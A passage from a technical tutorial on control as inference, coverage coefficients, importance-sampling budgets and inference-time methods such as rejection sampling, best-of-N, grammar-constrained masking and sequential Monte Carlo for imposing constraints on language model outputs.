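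Simulation gives poor estimates when few uncontrolled paths succeed. In another of Kappen's tests, a wall with two openings stopped most of the paths. Estimates from 100,000 uncontrolled paths were off by as much as 6 units of cost at some starting points. He then guided the simulated paths through the openings and corrected their weights for the guidance. With 100 guided paths, the largest error was about 0.1.

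Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, extend the idea to discrete states. The optimal probability of a next step is again the total probability of all the reweighted trajectories that begin with it. Control then becomes a standard problem in statistics, though it can be hard to solve. An exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory to stack four blocks on six locations, so they used approximate methods for larger cases. According to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), engineers have since applied path-integral control to systems with constraints, and one version continually recomputes its plan as the system moves.

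### Control as inference

Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats the calculation as inferring the policy's probable actions from evidence. Each step has an imaginary yes-or-no result, called an optimality variable, which is "yes" with probability exp(r(s,a)), or exp(r(s,a)/β) with a KL coefficient. Scores must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, and subtracting the highest possible score from all of them ensures that they are. The evidence is that every result was "yes", and conditioning on it by Bayes' rule gives the reweighted distribution over trajectories.

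For a prohibition, "yes" means that the step complied, but for a penalty it is an imagined random outcome that a violation can also get. A violation with a penalty of 3β gets a "yes" about 5% of the time, so discarding every trajectory with a "no" leaves a few violations, in the same proportion as under the reweighted policy.

Levine computes the answer with backward messages. Each message is the probability that all results from now on will be "yes", given the current state, and its logarithm times β is the soft value. He starts from a policy that gives all actions equal probability, but adding β log π_ref(a|s) to the score allows any other reference policy. This view is useful because many statistical inference methods can then be applied to control problems.

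### When reweighting also changes the luck

The exact results so far assume either that actions have deterministic outcomes or that the controller can set the outcome probabilities. When the environment itself is random, reweighting whole trajectories raises the probability of lucky outcomes as well as good actions.

Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to choose a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that has a 10% chance of paying 5 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average. Under trajectory reweighting, the sure reward has a weight of exp(1), about 2.7, and the gamble has a weight of 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(5), about 15.7. The gamble therefore gets 85% of the probability. Almost all of its weight comes from the winning trajectories, so under the reweighted distribution the gamble wins 94% of the time.

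In the real world it still wins 10% of the time. Choosing it with probability 85% earns 0.57 on average, less than the reference policy's 0.75. Subtracting the KL penalty leaves 0.30, so the change is much worse than keeping the reference policy.

KL control, which changes only the choice of action, weights the gamble by exp(0.5) and the alternative by exp(1), so it picks the gamble 38% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.81. Subtracting the KL penalty leaves 0.78, the most any policy can achieve.

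The size of the error depends on how widely outcomes vary compared with β:

| β | Gamble, trajectory reweighting | Gamble, KL control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 27% |
| 1 | 85% | 38% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% |
| 5 | 49% | 47.5% |

With a large β the two methods nearly agree, and trajectory reweighting is a usable approximation. With a small one, it can't be trusted.

The error is especially dangerous for safety constraints. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise scores 0. Under trajectory reweighting, its weight is at least 0.9 however large the penalty for the disaster, so the risk lowers the action's effective score by at most 0.105β. Under KL control, a penalty of 100β lowers it by 10β. Levine describes the mistake as assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics, and so can prevent the unlikely but terrible outcomes of risky actions. No real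 agent can do this, so he warns that the resulting policies can be disastrous.

Prohibitions run into the same difficulty. If the 90% and 10% chances of compliance after moves A and B came from the world rather than from the policy's later choices, conditioning on compliance would still pick A 90% of the time, but the rule would hold in only 82% of cases. Always picking A would raise this to 90%, and no policy could do better. When outcomes are random, a person may have to replace "never" with a bound on how often violations happen.

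### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair is to let the policy change while the world's probabilities stay as they are. The optimistic calculation gives an action the value

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log[average over s′ of exp(V(s′)/β)]

and the repaired one gives it the value

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + average over s′ of V(s′)

In both cases, V(s) is β log Σ π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/β), and the policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(Q(s,a)/β) and renormalizes. This calculation exponentiates values before averaging over the policy's possible actions, but takes an ordinary average over the environment's random outcomes.

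Levine shows that, among all policies that leave the dynamics unchanged, the repaired policy most closely matches the reweighted trajectories. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence from the policy's trajectories to the reweighted ones, the same direction as in the shortfall identity. In the gamble, the best real policy is still 1.44 nats away from the reweighted trajectories, and training cannot reduce that gap.

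With this correction, the equation is no longer linear. On the exponential scale, the desirabilities of an action's possible outcomes combine through a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one, so averaging over simulated paths no longer gives the right answer. Someone who needs speed may still prefer to approximate an ordinary control problem with one whose equation is linear. Todorov's slides show how to construct such an approximation. In their machine repair example, the resulting policy had a relative cost of 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the optimal policy and 1.64 for a random one.

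Someone imposing a safety rule may want more caution than minimizing average cost provides. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) adds a risk parameter that penalizes variability in cost when positive and favors it when negative. At zero, the method reduces to Todorov's original one. The paper keeps the equation linear by replacing the KL divergence with a related measure, but the controller must still be able to set the probabilities of outcomes.

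Researchers still treat optimism as an open design problem for inference-based methods. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) lists it as a known challenge and describes a correction that turns the inference back into maximizing expected reward. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) compares several kinds of inference as approximations to planning and finds that randomness in the environment is key to how they differ. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) uses no optimality variables and infers a distribution over policies instead of trajectories.

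### Unknown systems

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, make a different criticism, which still applies after Levine's repair. An agent that doesn't yet know how its environment works should sometimes try an action just to learn about it, and they argue that the inference view leaves this out.

In the paper's simplest example, one action gives a reward of 1, a second always gives either +2 or −2, and many others give slightly less than 1. The agent considers both possibilities for the second action equally likely. It should try that action once, because the result shows which action to choose from then on. On average, this loses 1.5 compared with an agent that knew the second action's reward from the start. A policy weighted by exp(expected reward/β) almost never tries the second action, because that action's expected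 reward is 0. The policy's losses grow at least in proportion to the number of actions.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) gives a version with many steps. An agent has to walk to the end of a chain of L states to find out whether the reward there is +1 or −1, and it can leave at any point. A policy built on exponentiated rewards leaves with probability one half at each state, so it needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach the end. The paper's method approximates the probability that the best policy would visit each state and take each action, and it reaches the end on the first attempt.

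Both papers keep inference but change what the agent infers. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that taking the log of the average exponential over the agent's beliefs about the system is a small but sufficient change. This is the same kind of optimism that fails in the gamble, where the agent learns nothing about the next draw from a lucky outcome. It helps here because the agent can find out whether an unknown reward is high and remember the answer. Similarly, *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) finds that control as inference is inherently risk-seeking but that its optimism can produce useful exploration. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) describes a choice among options with changing rewards in which exploration comes from the inference itself, with no added bonus.

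O'Donoghue and colleagues also accept that algorithms from the inference view perform extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty. This is often true when adding a constraint to a trained policy, because the policy already works and the score is given. The criticism matters more if the policy must learn by trial which actions comply.

### Text generators and agents

The problem of luck doesn't arise when a language model writes a single response, because the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, which reweighting is allowed to change. Each token leads to only one next text, and as Levine notes, conditioning on success can't change a transition when only one is possible. The two formulas for Q are then identical.

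This stops being true when the model uses tools. A search engine may return a useful page or an error, a command may succeed or fail, and a user may answer a question in many ways. These results appear in the transcript as text, like the model's own words, but the model doesn't choose them. Reweighting complete transcripts would therefore favor actions that happened to turn out well. The same happens if developers keep only an agent's successful runs and train the model to imitate them. A reckless command that usually does no harm will appear in many of those runs, while the runs in which it destroyed something will have been discarded.

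For an agent, the KL penalty should therefore cover only the tokens that the model writes, and the value of an action should be the ordinary average of the score over what the tools or the user might return. We can't tell from a single successful transcript whether the agent chose well or was lucky, so estimating that average requires several outcomes for the same action or a learned model that predicts the average score.

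## Checking that the trained policy already covers the constrained behaviour

Reweighting can only change how often the reference policy produces behavior it is already capable of. If a chatbot almost never answers in Welsh, for example, the rule "always answer in Welsh" still has a well-defined target distribution, but sampling from it may take too much compute. Before building anything, developers can check for this problem by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring how well they follow the rule.

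### The coverage coefficient

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well a reference policy covers a target π* by

C = average under π* of [π*(y) / π_ref(y)]

C is 1 when the two policies are identical, and a larger value means poorer coverage. If a response from the reference policy complies with a prohibition with probability p, the target policy makes every compliant response 1/p times as likely as the reference policy does, so C is 1/p. The simplest sampler draws complete responses from the reference policy until one complies, which takes 1/p draws on average. The first compliant response is an exact sample from the target.

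| Compliance of the reference policy | KL from the reference policy | C, and average draws needed | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 nats | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 100 | 299 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 1 million | 3 million |

A language model gives almost every text a non-zero probability, but this is a much weaker condition than good coverage. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore assumes, for run-time reweighting, that the reference policy already gives good responses a non-negligible probability.

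Coverage also differs from KL divergence, which averages the log of the same ratio. For a prohibition, C equals exp(KL), but C can be much larger than exp(KL) when only a small part of the target is rare under the reference policy. Suppose developers want 1% of responses to show a behavior that the reference policy shows once in a million responses. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, because 99% of the target's responses are ordinary ones. But C is about 101, because the other 1% are 10,000 times as likely under the target as under the reference policy. An exact sampler takes about 10,000 draws per response on average, since each ordinary response takes about one draw and each rare one about a million. That average equals the largest ratio, which some papers use as the coverage coefficient instead of C.

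Poor coverage also makes errors in the score more harmful. Huang, Block and colleagues prove this for a learned score with a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's own responses. For any method and any attainable coverage coefficient C of at least 16, there are cases where the method's true average score is at least ¼ × ε × √C lower than that of a policy whose coefficient is at most C. When ε is 0.1 and C is 100, the loss in those cases is at least 0.25, and extra computation can't remove it.

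### Why the number of samples grows as exp(KL)

Importance sampling estimates averages under a target policy by drawing responses from a different sampling policy and weighting each one by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the sampling policy. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(KL(target ‖ sampling policy)) draws are necessary and sufficient if the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average for responses drawn from the target.

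The KL divergence of the target from the reference policy is the average, over the target's responses, of the log ratio of their probability under the target to their probability under the reference policy. A typical response from the target is therefore about exp(KL) times as likely under the target as under the reference policy. With far fewer than exp(KL) draws from the reference policy, the sample probably contains none of the responses that should carry most of the weight. The change from too few draws to enough is sharp on a logarithmic scale, so the order of magnitude of the sample size matters most.

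With the fair coin from the first section as the reference and the coin that lands heads 90% of the time as the target, the KL divergence over 100 flips is 36.8 nats, and exp(36.8) is about 10^16. C is much larger, about 3 × 10^21, because a few sequences with unusually many heads have very large ratios. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this kind of example to argue that sample sizes based on the variance of the weights, which depends on C, can be needlessly large. C can be infinite when the KL divergence is finite. In that case, according to *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), the average squared error is infinite but the average absolute error may still be moderate.

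The rule can also underestimate the number of draws needed. In the earlier example with a rare behavior, it gives exp(0.08), or about one draw. That is enough for the ordinary 99% of responses, but the log-ratios of the other 1% are far from the average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the precise theorems include the spread of the log-ratios as well as exp(KL). For a rare part of the target, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the overall KL divergence with that of the rare part alone. Here that is 13.8 nats, which correctly gives about a million draws.

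### The critical budget

A better rule for choosing among the sampled responses does not avoid this problem. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) considers every rule that draws M complete responses independently and returns one of them, including rules that use exact knowledge of both distributions. The paper measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of responses. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no responses in common.

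The theorem covers problems in which the spread of the log-ratios keeps growing, as it can when responses get longer. Let d be the center of the log-ratios under the target and s their typical spread. If log M = d + bs, the smallest error that any rule can achieve approaches the share of the target's responses whose ratio is above M, meaning that their log-ratio is more than b spreads above d. These responses are usually missing from a sample of M responses from the reference policy, and no rule can return a response that the reference policy did not propose.

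For the 100 coin flips, d is 36.8 and s is 6.6. If we treat the log-ratios as normally distributed, the theorem gives these approximate limits:

| Candidates | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^10 | 0.98 |
| 10^13 | 0.84 |
| 10^16 | 0.50 |
| 7 × 10^18 | 0.16 |
| 5 × 10^21 | 0.02 |

Twenty billion candidates are therefore almost useless for matching this target, although they still improve on a single draw.

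The critical budget can grow exponentially with length even when each step needs only a small correction. In an example from Kurennoy and colleagues, the target picks each of two branches with probability 1/2, while the policy that proposes candidates picks one of them with probability 5/8. Each such choice adds 0.032 nats of KL divergence. The critical budget is about 630 candidates for a response with 200 independent choices, and about 10^14 for one with 1,000.

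Training runs into a similar limit when it has to find good responses by sampling. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, an algorithm must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of the largest ratio of target to reference probability and exp(R/β), where R is the highest possible score when the lowest is zero. The exp(R/β) term appears because a score with a limited range can only raise a response's probability by a limited factor. The section on training discusses whether training can extend coverage.

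### What step-by-step correction saves

The critical budget applies to selection among complete responses. Correcting a response while the policy is still writing it can be far cheaper.

Suppose a response has 200 independent steps, and the reference policy complies at each step with probability 90%. A whole response complies with probability 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion, so the sampler needs about 1.4 billion complete responses on average to find one that complies. If a checker can detect each failure immediately, the sampler only has to redraw the failed step. This takes about 1.1 tries per step, or 222 for the whole response. The target is 21 nats from the reference policy in both cases, but immediate checks require about exp(0.105) tries for each of the 200 steps, instead of about exp(21) tries for the whole response.

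*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a difference between two coverage coefficients, which are the largest probability ratio for a complete response and the largest ratio for a single action. The ratio for a response of H actions can be as high as 2^H even if no single action has a ratio above 2.

Redrawing failed steps gives the exact target in this example because every acceptable action leaves the same chance of complying later. When that chance varies, as it usually does, the sampler needs a judge that rates partial responses, which many papers call a process verifier or process reward model. For a prohibition, the ideal rating is the probability that the reference policy's continuation will comply, which is exp(V/β) from the previous section.

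A judge that only detects when compliance has become impossible is not enough to match the target, because it blocks violations too late, like the filter in the previous section. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with random bit strings that must contain at least one zero. With three bits, the target gives each of the seven acceptable strings a probability of 1/7. The step-by-step sampler intervenes only after two ones, so it produces 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the other six strings with probability 1/8. This judge is still good enough for someone who only needs one acceptable answer.

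### When the judge is too hard to compute

A rule can be easy to check on a finished response but very hard to judge partway through. Botta and colleagues use the knapsack problem as an example. The reference policy writes random bits, each bit decides whether to include an item, and the rule requires the included items to have a particular total weight. Checking a finished string only requires adding up the weights, but writing an acceptable one is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for every case would also solve a huge class of other problems that appear to have no efficient solution. The reference policy covers single actions very well, since it gives each bit probability one half, and all the difficulty is in knowing which bit to choose.

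In another construction, the answer is hidden in the policy itself. The policy writes random bits and then a last bit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret string, when the last bit makes it even. The constraint is that the number of ones must be even. For strings of D bits, any algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) calls to the policy on average in the worst case, because it can find the secret string only by trial and error.

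Similar results hold for image generators. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) studies scores built from squares of weighted sums of an image's values. Sampling the reweighted images can be intractable even if the score only penalizes the square of a single weighted sum. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for scores that instead reward the squares of a few such sums. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) finds that, for some scores, even approximate sampling is intractable unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

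These are worst cases, and many ordinary constraints can be judged well from a partial output. A missing bracket or a forbidden word is easy to spot early, but it is much harder to tell whether half a proof can become a correct one. It helps to know which kind of constraint you have before relying on step-by-step correction.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Developers usually train the judge on examples, so its ratings contain errors, and small errors can add up over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues consider random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, with *c* forbidden. Their judge overrates every partial string that ends in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the sampler picks *a* with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. After 400 letters, the total variation distance from the target distribution is about 0.37, although the sampler still never writes *c*. In another example,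 the judge's ratings arrive one step late, so they give no guidance and the sampler reproduces the reference policy.

Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler can repair such errors by sometimes deleting the latest action, and the next section covers this method. If every rating is within a fixed factor of the true value and the final score is exact, the sampler gets as close to the target as desired, in time that grows as a modest power of the length.

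Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion under a different assumption. They allow each rating to differ by a factor of up to 1 + ε from the average of the judge's own ratings one step later. In the worst case, any sampler needs time proportional to at least (1 + ε)^(2T/3) for T steps. For 200 steps, this factor is about 330,000 when ε is 10% and about 4 when ε is 1%. The error per step therefore has to shrink roughly as 1/T to avoid running time that grows exponentially with T. The two results are compatible because one-step errors of 10% can compound to a factor of 190 million over 200 steps, far above the fixed factor that Rohatgi and colleagues assume.

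Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, tested how well coverage and judge accuracy predict the behavior of samplers that repeatedly copy promising partial responses and drop weak ones. They used a language model with one prompt as the reference policy and the same model with another prompt as the target. Sampling error tended to be lower when coverage of single actions was better and when the judge was more accurate. On mathematics problems, however, the sampler often gave more correct answers when the judge was less accurate. Coverage and judge accuracy therefore help predict how closely a sampler will match its target, but the correctness of its answers has to be measured separately.

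### Running the check

The first step is to sample responses from the reference policy, using the finished system's settings, and count how many comply. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) finds that coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training or selection to succeed. The paper advises against relying on a language model's average prediction loss instead, since it can be a poor guide to that success.

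The compliance rate needs an error bar. The usual formula, based on a normal distribution, works badly when successes are rare, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count, is safer. For 3 compliant responses out of 1,000, the usual 95% interval runs from below zero to 0.64%, while the exact one runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. The exact interval implies that one compliant response takes between about 115 and 1,600 draws on average. The three successes are also worth reading, because a checker that wrongly passes one response in a thousand could have produced one of them.

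If no response complies, the rate may be low or zero, and the sample can't show which. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the exact 95% upper limit on the rate after n failures as 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. For 1,000 failures the limit is 0.37%, so getting a compliant response probably takes at least 270 draws on average. That average has no upper limit, because the lower limit on the rate is zero. Common methods such as the bootstrap, which resamples the data, give an interval from zero to zero here, which makes the behaviour look impossible.

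If a developer has never seen the policy produce the behavior, they can write an acceptable response by hand and look up the probability that the reference policy gives each token. If only a few tokens are very unlikely, correcting those tokens may be enough. If the probabilities are low throughout, more sampling is unlikely to help.

For a graded score, the developer can give each of N sampled responses a weight of exp(score/β) and divide each weight by their sum. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimates the KL divergence of the target from the reference policy as log N minus the entropy of these weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. The estimate can never exceed log N, so with 100 responses it is at most 4.6 nats, even if the true divergence is larger. An estimate near log N means that one response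 has almost all the weight and the sample is too small.

The check has to measure compliance separately on each prompt that matters. Suppose the reference policy always complies on 99% of prompts but only once in a million tries on the rest. The pooled compliance rate is 99%, which suggests about one draw per compliant response, but the true average across prompts is about 10,000. A small test set may also miss the worst prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the risk in a larger set of prompts by measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted response, then extrapolating from the highest of these probabilities. When 900 samples were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

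## Imposing the constraint while the policy runs

If the reference policy covers the constrained behaviour well enough, a developer can leave the network unchanged and change only how responses are sampled. The methods below are all meant to sample from the reweighted policy, but most only approximate it. Some score complete responses, while others steer the policy during generation.

We can compare them using the first section's example, in which the reference policy breaks a rule in 20% of responses, each violation scores −3β, and the reweighted policy breaks the rule in 1.2% of responses.

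### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws a complete response from the reference policy and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the score. If it rejects the response, it draws again. The chance of drawing and then accepting a response is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), so the output follows the reweighted policy exactly. In the example, the sampler accepts every compliant response and 5% of the violations, and it needs 1.23 draws on average. For a prohibition, it draws until a response complies.

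The method needs only samples, scores and the bound r_max. Overestimating the highest score by 2β multiplies the average number of draws by about 7.4. The number of draws also varies between responses, which is a problem for a service that has to answer within a fixed time.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N complete responses, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. The draws can run in parallel, so with enough hardware the user waits little longer than for one response. There is no β to set; instead, a larger N moves the policy further from the reference.

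Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy as log N − (N−1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 3.6 nats for N = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when no two responses share a score and each response is so unlikely that N draws rarely repeat one. Otherwise, it can be far too high. For example, if the policy is a fair coin and heads scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the rule-breaking example, the divergence of best-of-4 with ties broken at random is only 0.21 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

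When the score has only two values, best-of-N keeps the original proportions among responses with the same score, so it is also a reweighted policy. Best-of-4 leaves violations in 0.16% of responses, the same rate as a penalty of about 5β. This does not hold with more than two values, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses. Their probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5%, and their scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the middle response half the time, although it scores only slightly more than the most common one. The average score under best-of-4 is 0.24, at a KL divergence of 0.42 nats from the original policy. A reweighted policy at the same divergence averages 0.32 because it puts more probability on the highest-scoring response.

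Best-of-N still does well in practice. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which it traded off quality against KL divergence as well as or better than policies trained by reinforcement learning. It also tends to exploit errors in the score, which a later section covers.

### Soft best-of-N and Metropolis–Hastings

Soft best-of-N also draws N responses and scores them, but it then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/β). As N grows, its output distribution approaches the reweighted policy. The 2025 paper bounds the KL divergence from the reweighted policy to the sampler's output by log(1 + (C − 1)/N), where C is the coverage coefficient from the previous section. For C = 100, the bound is 0.69 nats with 100 responses and 0.09 nats with 1,000.

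Independence Metropolis–Hastings draws its candidates one at a time and keeps a current response. A new candidate replaces the current response with probability exp((new score − current score)/β), or with certainty if it scores at least as high. When the budget runs out, the sampler returns the current response. The violation rates in the example are:

| Draws | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N | Metropolis–Hastings |
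|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

Best-of-N overshoots the 1.2% target and moves towards a complete ban. The other two approach the target from above, so stopping early leaves the constraint too weak. Phan and colleagues prove a similar general result for soft best-of-N. For any N, its output is no further from the reference policy in KL divergence than the reweighted policy is. The entropy-based estimate from the previous section, averaged over many batches, gives an upper bound on how far the output has moved, and this average exceeds the reweighted policy's divergence by at most 0.69 nats.

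The candidates can also come from any other policy q whose probabilities the developer can compute, such as the same model with a prompt that states the rule. The weight of a candidate y is then π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / q(y), and picking one in proportion to these weights is called importance resampling. Metropolis–Hastings can use the ratio of the same weights. The developer needs far fewer candidates when q is closer to the target than the reference policy is.

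Wang and colleagues also describe best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. It comes close to the reweighted policy if the scores are uniformly distributed.

All these samplers choose among complete responses, so the number of candidates they need grows exponentially, as described in the previous section. A partial remedy is to generate a block of tokens at a time and keep the best of N blocks. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally reaches similar tradeoffs with about a tenth as many candidates. This method needs a way to judge an unfinished response.

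### Masking forbidden tokens

Format rules are the most common constraints that software can check on unfinished text. Programs often need a language model's output in a fixed format, such as JSON or SQL. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero and renormalizes. This requires access to the model's next-token probabilities, but it doesn't change the model, and generation remains fast.

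The mask checks whether a valid completion exists, but not how probable one is. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with five-bit strings. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the model gives every five-bit string the same probability, the target gives each valid one 1/17, or about 6%. With masking, the model still writes 0 first half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears 50% of the time. This is the late blocking described earlier. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the finding to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

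The mask also doesn't guarantee a valid result. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit, even though the mask allows every token. Their stricter mask blocks any token that would make it impossible to finish a valid text within the length limit. To build it, they write the rule as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states, and work backwards from the accepting states.

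The one-step rule from the section on single actions would correct the distortion, but it requires, for each token, the probability that the model's own continuation after it will be valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls this the survival probability.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) avoids computing survival probabilities by using the masked model to propose candidates for Metropolis–Hastings. Every candidate is then valid, and the distance from the target shrinks steadily as the sampler runs. A candidate's weight is easy to compute because π_ref(y)/q(y) is the product, over all steps, of the total probability that the model gave to allowed tokens. This product is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the other strings. The share of 00000 falls from 50% with one draw to 27% with two, 8% with five and 6.1% with eight.

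Park and colleagues instead introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. Their algorithm, ASAp, repeatedly generates text and uses these samples to adjust the token probabilities towards the target. It must repeat this for every request.

Özgü and colleagues train the correction in advance. They draw 1,000 unconstrained responses for each grammar, run them through the parser, and label every token by whether the finished response was valid. They then train a small model to predict this label from the parser's state and the candidate token. During generation, the system multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction. They tested the method on formulas over strings of bits and on SQL queries, and measured KL divergence from the exact target. Averaged over grammars, the versions with full access to the parser's state had a divergence 4 to 5 times lower than masking and about 10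 times lower than ASAp. These versions took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. In a smaller comparison of speed alone, Metropolis–Hastings was 2.4 to 20 times slower per valid response than the learned correction.

The correction is approximate because the model may continue two texts differently even when they leave the parser in the same state. It must also be retrained for each grammar and each language model, though this takes only minutes. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself while the mask is in place.

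### Guiding each token with a learned predictor

The same idea works for rules that no parser can check, such as a ban on insults. In FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021), a classifier estimates from a partial text the probability that the finished text will have the desired property. FUDGE multiplies each candidate token's probability by this estimate and renormalizes. Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues) uses a learned scorer of partial texts either to adjust token probabilities or to choose the best of several blocks of tokens. Adjusting the probabilities can reproduce the reweighted policy if the scorer is exact. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that always choosing the best candidate can't reproduce it.

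For a graded score, the predictor has to estimate the average of exp(score/β) rather than the average score. Suppose β is 1, one token always leads to a score of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both tokens have an average score of 1, but their average exponentials are 2.7 and 4.2. If the reference policy gives the two tokens equal probability, the target policy gives the second one a probability of 61%.

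The cost is small if the predictor can rate every possible next token in a single pass. The accuracy depends heavily on how developers train it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the language model GPT-2 Medium and the opening words "I bought this". The target multiplied the probability of each text by a classifier's probability that it was a one-star review. They compared four ways of training the predictor with two ways of training the language model itself:

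| Method | KL from the policy to the target | KL from the target to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, contrastive training | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Guidance, SIXO | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Guidance, reinforcement learning | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Guidance, FUDGE | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Trained policy, distributional policy gradient | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Trained policy, PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 |

Contrastive training raises the ratings of partial texts that lead to target samples and lowers the ratings of those that the guided model tends to produce. On this task, guidance with a well-trained predictor came closer to the target than either trained policy. But on a harder task, where the model had to write 15 tokens that led into a given ending, guidance with the contrastive predictor left a divergence of 24 nats, compared with 13 for the better of the two trained policies.

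### Sequential Monte Carlo

Guidance cannot recover from a wrong prediction. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the damage by generating K partial responses, called particles, in parallel. At each step it adds a token to every particle, weights each particle by the predictor's new rating divided by its old one, and draws K particles with replacement in proportion to these weights. This tends to copy promising particles and drop poor ones. At the last step, the true score replaces the predictor's rating. If the tokens come from a guided model instead of the reference policy, each weight is also multiplied by the reference policy's token probability divided by the guided model's, as in importance resampling.

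Because the last step uses the true score, the distribution of outputs approaches the reweighted policy as the number of particles, K, grows, even with an imperfect predictor. A poor predictor requires more particles. Running K particles takes about K times as much computation as generating one response.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on a rare behaviour, using a small model that writes children's stories. They targeted stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic, which testers might want for finding a model's weaknesses. Rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of draws to find such stories, and importance resampling with candidates from the unguided model generally found none. With a learned predictor and repeated resampling, the same unguided model gave nearly exact samples once K was large enough. When the predictor also guided the choice of tokens, a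 K several orders of magnitude smaller was enough, and resampling along the way made no visible difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from the predictor. For format rules, Dang and colleagues similarly report that their stricter mask, combined with a simple statistical model of the language model's continuations, needed far fewer particles than ordinary masking.

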